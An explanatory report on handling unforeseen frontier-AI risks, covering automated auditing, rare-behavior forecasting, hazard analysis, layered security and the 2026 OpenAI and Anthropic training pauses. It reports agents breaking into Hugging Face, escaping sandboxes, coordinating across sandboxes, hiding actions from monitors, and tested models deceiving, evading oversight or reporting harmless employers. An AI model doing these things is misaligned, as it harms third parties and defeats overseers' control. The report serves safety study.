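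Even a correct rating of a model can go out of date before the next release. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated network that the version AISI first tested had never finished. Extending a trend also works only for skills that someone already measures, and no trend line covered the ability of agents in separate sandboxes to organize a joint attack.

### Open-ended red teaming and automated auditing

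In a fixed test, the designers choose the tasks in advance. In open-ended red teaming, testers follow up whatever looks odd, so they can find behavior that nobody thought to test for. People are slow at this, and developers now use models to do much of it. Anthropic's Petri, an open-source tool released in October 2025, works as follows:

1. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, such as an assistant that discovers its employer is hiding something.
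2. An auditor model creates the setting. It writes the tested model's instructions, plays the user and makes up the results of any tools.
3. The auditor reads each reply and decides what to try next. It can also return to an earlier point and take the conversation in another direction.
4. A judge model scores the finished conversations for dozens of behaviors, such as deception.
5. Researchers read the conversations with the most worrying scores.

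In its first trial, Petri tested 14 models with 111 descriptions and found cases of deception, attempts to escape oversight and help with harmful requests. Some models also tried to report their employer for wrongdoing even when the conduct was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. They may have been responding more to the pattern of a whistleblower story than to any harm.

Petri's tests can move far from the researcher's description, but they still start from it. The judge can also miss behavior that fits none of its categories, and the tested model may detect that the situation is artificial.

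Researchers can measure how much auditing tools miss by planting a problem and checking whether the tools find it. In July 2025, Anthropic reported such an experiment with a model it had trained to have a hidden goal. A single auditing agent discovered the goal in 13 percent of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42 percent. The agents were therefore useful, but one agent's failure to find a problem would have been very weak evidence that the model had none.

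OpenAI uses automated attackers mainly to strengthen models against known kinds of attack. Its GPT-Red system writes malicious prompts, and the company trains new models to resist them. OpenAI reports that the share of indirect prompt injections that failed rose from 96.23 percent with earlier models to 99.79 percent with Astra. If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 100 would succeed would be about 19 percent against Astra, compared with 98 percent before. The improvement is large, but prompt injection was already at the top of OWASP's list.

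After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI also built a test based on that failure, giving models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and leaving tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went after those targets in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. The company later added a caution to Astra's system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings, partly because models can recognize tests.

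### Forecasting rare behavior

A behavior that never appears in 1,000 tests may still appear when people send a model billions of requests. The rule of three puts an upper limit on how common the behavior could be. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to estimate how common it is by measuring how close the model came to failing.

A model's answers vary, so the same request can produce a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. Jones and colleagues measure this chance, p, for each request in the test. Most of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest values of p, so they study how those values grow as the number of requests increases. They first convert p into a score:

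ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher score means a more dangerous request. If ψ is the score that one request in n reaches or exceeds, then for large n the relationship is roughly a straight line:

log(1/n) = a × ψ + b

The researchers find a and b from the ten highest test scores. They then put in a larger n and convert the resulting score back into a probability.

Each tenfold increase in n therefore multiplies the logarithm of p by the same fraction. In an invented example, the worst of 100 requests has a 0.1 percent chance of a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 percent chance. The base-10 logarithm of p rises from −3 to −2, so the fraction is two thirds. The remaining rows of the table use the same fraction.

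| Number of requests | Logarithm of p | Chance of harm from the worst request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −3 | 0.1 percent |
| 1,000 | −2 | 1 percent |
| 10,000 | −1.33 | 4.6 percent |
| 100,000 | −0.89 | 13 percent |
| 1,000,000 | −0.59 | 26 percent |

A developer who stopped at 1,000 requests might consider the model fairly safe, but the curve suggests that someone will eventually find a request that works about one time in four.

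Jones and colleagues tested the method on older Claude models, generating up to 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across all the combinations of sizes they tried, the share was 72 percent. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some forecasts must have been very far off. Most of these involved tiny probabilities, since the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02.

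Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones, because they give developers false confidence. The method's forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the results instead of just the highest. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist shutdown, with an average error of 0.05. However, a model's answers may not match what it does as an agent.

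The largest forecasts covered only about a thousand times as many requests as the test, so a forecast for billions of requests would depend on the line staying straight much further out. Like the Good–Turing estimate, the method also assumes that future requests resemble the tested ones. Someone also has to define the harmful behavior before anyone can measure p, so the method can forecast rare cases of a known danger but not a danger that nobody has described.

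### Hazard analysis: an illustration

In hazard analysis, a team examines the system around a model to find ways that system could cause harm. One method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), comes from the work of MIT engineer Nancy Leveson and treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every part works as designed. The team first lists the losses it wants to prevent, then draws a diagram showing who controls what and the information each controller receives. For each command, the team asks what would happen if the controller didn't give it, gave it in the wrong situation, gave it too early or too late, or stopped it too soon or continued it too long. Finally, the team works out how each of these could happen.

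Suppose a clinic has an AI agent that installs patches on its appointment server at night, and a technician who can stop the agent. The clinic has already considered that the agent might miss a patch or install a faulty one. Going through the commands reveals other dangers.

| Command | What goes wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Install the patch | Comes before the nightly backup | The clinic cannot undo a bad update |
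| Install the patch | Comes too late | The server is down when patients arrive |
| Stop the agent | Comes halfway through an update | Part of the appointment list is unreadable |
| Restart the server | Never comes | The old, vulnerable program keeps running |

The missing restart is especially easy to overlook because nothing has broken. The agent installed the patch and accurately reported that it had. The technician read the report and closed the task, and each left the restart to the other. Once the team finds this gap, they can easily fix it by having the agent report which version is running as well as which one it installed.

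The team can use probabilistic risk assessment to find which hazards matter most, since STPA does not show this. Engineers developed the method for industries such as nuclear power. It starts from an event, traces each sequence of events that could follow, and multiplies the probabilities along each sequence.

Suppose that 12 serious flaws a year affect the server, with all the numbers invented. The agent fails to install the patch in time in 5 percent of cases. An alert should then reach the technician, but fails to in 10 percent of those cases. When it does arrive, the technician is too slow 20 percent of the time. The expected number of times a year that the server stays exposed is:

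12 × 0.05 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.168

That is about once in six years, assuming that the agent and the alert fail independently. If half of the agent's failures come from a network outage that also blocks the alert, the alert fails in 55 percent of cases and the total rises to 0.384, or more than once in three years. Drawing the paths and asking what they have in common reveals this shared outage, a hazard that nobody had listed.

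In this calculation, every installed patch still counts as a success. If 2 percent of the installed patches never take effect because nobody restarts the server, that adds 0.228 exposures a year (12 × 0.95 × 0.02), which is more than the original estimate. Probabilistic risk assessment therefore depends on a good list of hazards, and STPA can help provide one.

Both methods have been used for a long time in other industries, but only recently in frontier AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* mentions two proposals from 2025 that adapt methods from nuclear power and aviation, and describes such applications as still limited. In another 2025 study, Simon Mylius applied STPA to a published safety argument for controlling an AI agent and found causes of failure that a less structured analysis might miss. Nobody has shown that such an analysis predicted a real incident at an AI developer.

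STPA would at least have raised some of the right questions about OpenAI's tests. "Stop the test" is a command, so the team would have had to ask what happens if an alarm sounds and nobody gives that command. This happened in June 2026, when agents took over the package store and the on-call staff let the run continue. But the analyst also has to draw the diagram correctly. A diagram with no link between the sandboxes would have left out the channel through which the agents cooperated.

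### Writing and pricing scenarios

Some dangers involve so many people and systems that no team can diagram them completely. For these, *Dark Speculation* proposes that one group write detailed stories about how a catastrophe could unfold, including what might cause it and what could stop it. Underwriters, who estimate risks for insurers, then judge how often such an event might occur and how much damage it would do. Decision makers combine the results to inform their decisions, whether or not anyone sells insurance.

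The simplest version multiplies each scenario's yearly probability by its damage and adds the results to get the expected yearly loss. In an invented example, one scenario has a 2 percent chance a year and would do $100 million in damage, so it adds $2 million. A second has a 1-in-2,000 chance a year and would do $20 billion in damage, so it adds $10 million. If nobody had written the second scenario, the total would have been $2 million instead of $12 million.

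The proposal sensibly keeps writers and underwriters separate. People who have to defend a probability may avoid imagining anything that sounds far-fetched, while those who invented a story may come to overestimate its likelihood. A detailed story gives the underwriters more to check, because they can judge the plausibility of each step.

Even so, the prices would rest mostly on judgment. Insurers can estimate storm damage from decades of claims, but no such records exist for AI catastrophes. The proposal is therefore more promising for lengthening the list of dangers than for calculating the total, and it is not yet known to have found a danger that other methods missed.

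### What company frameworks and the EU Code require

In its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI promised to continually look for and analyze "unknown unknowns," meaning categories of catastrophic risk that it did not yet know about.

The April 2025 version no longer makes this a separate commitment. It calls for a broader assessment of risks, with advice from outside experts, and sets five criteria for the categories that OpenAI tracks. Each risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, substantially new compared with earlier technology, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement meet these criteria.

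Five other topics, including sandbagging, became "research categories" for further study. These categories are useful, as Apollo's results on sandbagging show, but they can include only dangers that someone already suspects. A requirement that dangers be measurable also excludes any that nobody has imagined.

OpenAI has also expanded its threat model in response to events. In February 2026, it based its analysis of severe cyber harm on profiles of human attackers who might use its models. By September, it had added the danger that the model itself might take harmful, unauthorized actions, even during development. This is an improvement, but it came after agents had broken into another company.

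The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks for a more explicit search. Signing it is voluntary, and it gives developers one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and requires signatories to do the following:

- They always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
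- They compile a list of other risks the model could pose to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. For this they consider what is known about similar models, serious incidents and near misses.
- They analyze the listed risks, decide which are systemic, and write scenarios for each of those.
- They include open-ended testing in their evaluations, to look for unexpected behavior and emergent properties.
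- They use elicitation strong enough to match what people who misuse the model could realistically achieve.

This is closer to OpenAI's 2023 promise than OpenAI's current framework is. But the Code requires only an "appropriate" number of scenarios, so a developer can comply with a short list and miss a great deal. The duty to learn from near misses also depends on people recognizing them, which OpenAI failed to do before the Hugging Face break-in.

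*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that most standards for managing AI risk predate general-purpose models and were meant for systems with a narrow function. Risk management normally begins with the system's purpose, its likely users and the conditions in which it will operate. A company that makes a medical device can specify these, but the developer of a frontier model can only guess at most of its uses.

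The review sorts the remaining gaps by cause, because different causes need different remedies. For some gaps, scientists do not yet agree on what works, as with most methods for finding unlisted hazards. For others, AI developers' practices conflict with established risk management. For the rest, people agree on what to do but fail to do it, as when OpenAI let its test continue after the alarm in June.

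## Protection that does not depend on foreseeing the risk

A defender who can't list the attacks in advance can still choose measures that limit the harm from many of them. A clinic that keeps a copy of its records on a disconnected disk can recover from ransomware, a faulty update or a fire without predicting which one will happen.

Security measures have four main purposes. Prevention stops an attack from working, containment limits how far a successful attack can spread, detection alerts people to it, and recovery restores what it damaged. Prevention often depends on knowing the attack in advance, as with a filter for known malicious phrases, but some preventive measures remove a class of flaws before anyone finds them.

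### How each measure works against an unlisted attack

**Least privilege** means giving each person, program or agent only the access it needs. In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to the US Congress, Meserole (2026) warns about the "lethal trifecta" of an agent being able to read private data, take in untrusted content and communicate with outsiders. Meserole, who heads an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, suggests that no single agent should have all three abilities for riskier uses. The email assistant, for example, could no longer leak private mail once it had lost both ways of sending information out. Dividing the abilities among several agents helps only if those agents can't pass messages to each other freely, and in July OpenAI's agents found a way to pass them.

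**Isolation** confines a program so that an attacker who takes it over doesn't also gain access to everything else. Meserole divides an agent into the model, the harness, the environment it runs in and the external tools it uses. Failures of the model and harness are hard to predict, but engineers can set fixed rules for the environment and tools. For example, a machine with no route to the internet can't leak data over the internet, whatever text the model has read.

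**Memory-safe languages**, such as Rust, block most memory-safety flaws, so rewriting old software in one removes flaws that nobody has found. Meserole notes that AI agents can help with the rewriting. But a rewrite does not remove mistakes in a program's logic, and it can add new ones. Stenberg estimates that rewriting curl in a memory-safe language would have prevented only a small share of its recent vulnerabilities.

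**Formal proof** takes a lot of work, so it suits small components that protect large systems. The clinic's supplier could write one short program that releases a letter only to the patient it belongs to, and make every other part of the software go through that program to get a letter. Proving that program correct would protect the letters from flaws in the calendar or the payment page, as long as there is no other way to reach them.

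**Anomaly detection** looks for departures from normal behavior instead of matching known attacks. A receptionist's account that downloads 5,000 letters at night is suspicious whatever method the attacker used. The difficulty is false alarms. Suppose a developer runs a million agent sessions a day, ten of which involve an attack. A detector that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless sessions produces about 10,000 false alarms a day. If a slower second check dismisses 99 percent of those and keeps 90 percent of the detected attacks, people have to review about 100 false alarms and eight attacks each day.

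OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system with several stages. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. These look for possible results of an attack (unauthorized access, data theft, destruction and attempts to defeat safeguards), so the system may catch methods that nobody has seen before. Monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it watches.

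**Rehearsed recovery** means practicing, before an attack, how to return to normal operation. A clinic that has never restored its records from a backup may discover during an emergency that the disk is unreadable or that only a former employee knew the password. Recovery works against nearly anything that destroys data, but not against theft.

### How layers multiply and how a shared cause undoes the gain

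Suppose an attack has to get past three layers of defense, each of which fails 10 percent of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail together is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. But a single cause, such as a flaw in software that all of them use, may disable every layer at once. If this happens with probability c, and each of n layers otherwise fails with probability q, the chance that all of them fail is:

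c + (1 − c) × qⁿ

The table adjusts q so that each layer still fails 10 percent of the time overall.

| Chance of a shared failure (c) | All three layers fail | All four layers fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.11% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

A fourth layer makes total failure ten times less likely when the layers are independent. With a 1 percent chance of a shared failure, the fourth layer makes almost no difference, and the defender would do better to find and remove the shared cause. OpenAI's package store was one such cause. Since the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI has removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research environment. It has also designed its network controls so that an attacker who takes over one workload or supporting service still can't reach the internet without permission.

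Layers of protection can share a cause of failure that is hard to see. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool used by popular web software such as Node.js, Bun and Envoy. Two layers from different suppliers could both contain Brotli, so the same malicious file could defeat both. Brotli's developers had fixed the mistake in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they did not release a new version then. Ordinary maintenance can therefore remove a vulnerability nobody has identified, but users are protected only once they receive the repaired version.

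The multiplication also assumes that an attacker gets only one try. If the attacker can make 20 independent attempts at each layer and keep their progress, the chance of getting through all three rises from 0.1 percent to about 68 percent. Layers work best when someone notices the attempts to get past them. If each failed attempt has a 30 percent chance of setting off an alarm that ends the attack, the chance of getting through falls to about 2 percent, even with unlimited attempts.

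Real systems provide some evidence that layers help. LWN, a Linux news site, quotes Anthropic as saying that Mythos Preview found memory flaws in the Linux kernel, many of which an attacker could trigger remotely. Anthropic credited the kernel's layered defenses with limiting what the model could do with these flaws, even after several thousand scans. But the kernel was much easier to exploit for attackers who already had an account, as OpenAI's 948 exploits later showed.

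### Staged release and stopping rules

In a staged release, a developer gives a new model to a few users first and expands access only if nothing goes badly wrong. Suppose a model causes an unforeseen failure once in 10,000 sessions. The failure would probably not appear in a first stage of 1,000 sessions, but it would appear about ten times in a second stage of 100,000. A developer who stopped there would avoid the roughly 1,000 failures expected in ten million sessions.

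OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when a limited number of employees used a model built for long tasks, it failed in ways the company's tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access.

Staged release works poorly when a single failure could be catastrophic, because even the first stage may be too large. Keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe either. According to OpenAI, a model it intended only for internal research was the main driver of the attack on Hugging Face.

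A stopping rule states in advance what will halt the work. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue despite an alarm. Under the new rule, the monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it finds a likely violation of a critical boundary. Unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even if they don't yet understand what happened.

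The rule still depends on the monitor detecting something. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified the fixes.

Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that on November 22 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that all AI developers agree not to pass a common level of capability until they can monitor their models better. One possible measure is how well a model predicts the next token in a fixed set of text. On OpenAI's internal code, the average error (cross-entropy loss) was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki thinks new capabilities may appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70,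 though he doesn't know what they would be.

Such a limit could apply to capabilities that nobody can name yet, which is its main attraction. But each developer uses different data, so their scores are not comparable, and later training can make a model more capable without changing its score. Pachocki therefore wants several measures combined with common standards, though the developers have not agreed to any of this.

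### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused research-cluster runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then examined each workload separately. It also stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI cited the break-in and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity as its reasons.

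During those two weeks, the company strengthened and attacked its own research environments and extended its monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and used smaller runs to test the safeguards and the models' behavior. According to *Path to Astra*, the largest run restarted on August 28.

These repairs did not prevent another escape. In September, a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* links this pause to agents that had acted unexpectedly on US government websites, because OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing those cases, but OpenAI's later account cites the configuration error.

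Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of the restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source components and mistakes in the setup of OpenAI's own services, and used them to leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI patched the software, tightened its network limits, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on October 1.

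OpenAI said the exercise had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. This is a weaker claim than saying that no route exists. The test was much more demanding than a checklist, but OpenAI decided for itself when it had tested enough, and fixing the flaws it found doesn't show that few remain. OpenAI expects more pauses, according to Teknisk Ukeblad.

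On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developer intends. Amodei said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay.

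Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is using the delay to move more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. It has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is also replacing outside software with its own, partly written with Claude. This reduces its exposure to flaws in widely shared components, but programs written with the same model could contain the same mistakes.

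Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It will now wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to research later ones. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days.

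In early December 2026, OpenAI's training is running again, while Anthropic's next pretraining run is still on hold. OpenAI has held back GPT-6.1 Astra but released the GPT-6.2 models in November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Anthropic is continuing smaller research projects, and Amodei says it will extend the delay if its security progress is unsatisfactory in January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic's approach suits unforeseen risks better than OpenAI's because Anthropic didn't wait for an accident before pausing. But there is no public test for when to resume, so outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the delay achieved its purpose.

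### Turning one party's surprise into common knowledge

When a developer reports a danger it did not foresee, other developers can learn of it before they encounter it themselves. An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong, while a flaw report describes a weakness that someone could exploit, ideally before anyone does. OpenAI's disclosure of the Brotli flaw led to repaired versions and a public record, and the company has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

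The six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Meserole wants clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export law, and on when information they give to government agencies could become public. He also argues that a few useful warnings are better than a large amount of technical detail.

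All four developers whose models broke into real companies during Irregular's tests belong to the forum. Its channel did not prevent the break-ins from recurring, mainly because it carries only what members have noticed and choose to send.

Flaws in AI models also need a different reporting system from flaws in ordinary software. A malicious prompt that works on one company's model may work on several others, so a report to one developer can leave the rest exposed. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes standard flaw reports, legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith, and a way to pass each report to everyone the flaw affects. Wider sharing gives attackers more chances to learn of a flaw, so the affected companies need to get the details before the public does.

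Most of this remains voluntary. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and say a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into law. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office without undue delay. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. The law defines such incidents mostly by deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a break-in that only exposes data might not count.

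Amodei wants US federal law to require public reports of serious incidents, and risk assessments before companies train a new model or use it internally. The companies chose the pauses and the 14-day wait themselves and can reverse those decisions.

### Developing defensive technology first

Reports help people respond to dangers that have already appeared. Funders can also try to prepare defenses beforehand by paying for protective technology ahead of harmful technology. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) calls this differential technological development. The order in which inventions arrive can matter even if all of them arrive eventually, much as a vaccine is more useful before an outbreak than after it.

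Private companies have too little reason to pay for some of this work. A safer version of a free software library benefits everyone who uses it, but nobody has to pay its developers. The National Academies add that in the early days of the internet, security often came second because it was hard to measure, while companies could easily demonstrate new capabilities.

The main objection is that no one can fund defense alone, because a grant for finding flaws also pays for a skill that attackers want. Meserole favors giving defenders these capabilities first, but calls them "inherently dual-use." He also warns that distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the answers of another developer's model, can copy the abilities without the safeguards. A defensive model might therefore help attackers even if its developer never releases it.

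This objection is strong against funding better search tools but much weaker against funding what those tools produce. An attacker gains little from reading a published memory-safe version of a library, and the same is true of tested backups, narrower permissions and proofs of important components. Funders can give priority to projects whose results would help an attacker very little if they became public. Finding the flaws still requires dual-use skill, but much of that skill already exists. Labor to repair the flaws and install the fixes is scarcer, which is why programs such as Patch the Planet pay engineers to help maintainers.

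### General resilience or protection against listed threats

Protection against a listed threat is usually cheaper and easier to measure. The DNA-screening companies could count how many dangerous sequences their software caught after the update, but nobody can count the unknown attacks that a network's design has prevented. A team can measure substitutes, such as how long it takes to restore the records or how many machines one stolen account can reach. Exercises also help, and in November OpenAI announced that outside researchers would use its models to challenge its own defenses. But an organization can do well on all of these and still fail against a new threat.

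The larger worry is unlimited spending, since there could always be one more unlisted attack. Suppose a clinic wants to set a limit and knows of a flaw that has a 10 percent chance of costing it $100,000 this year. A $2,000 patch would remove that expected loss of $10,000, so the clinic should install it first.

The clinic then considers spending $10,000 on offline backups and regular drills, which would cut the cost of any other attack from $100,000 to $40,000. This would save $60,000 per attack, so it is worthwhile if the combined chance of all other attacks is above about 17 percent a year. The clinic can compare that figure with how often similar clinics have suffered serious attacks of any kind, without having to list the possible attacks or estimate the chance of each one.

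Suppose another $10,000 would reduce the remaining loss by the same proportion, from $40,000 to $16,000. That would save $24,000 per attack, so the chance of an attack would have to be above about 42 percent to justify the spending. Each further measure is harder to justify, which gives the clinic a reason to stop.

The calculation is less useful for disasters that are extremely rare or whose damage has no clear upper limit, because the result depends almost entirely on a guess. Bengio and colleagues write that governments can entrench ineffective measures by acting early, but can leave people exposed by waiting for conclusive evidence. Measures that also help with ordinary problems are the safest to adopt early. For example, a clinic that can restore its records in an hour benefits when a disk fails, even if it is never attacked.
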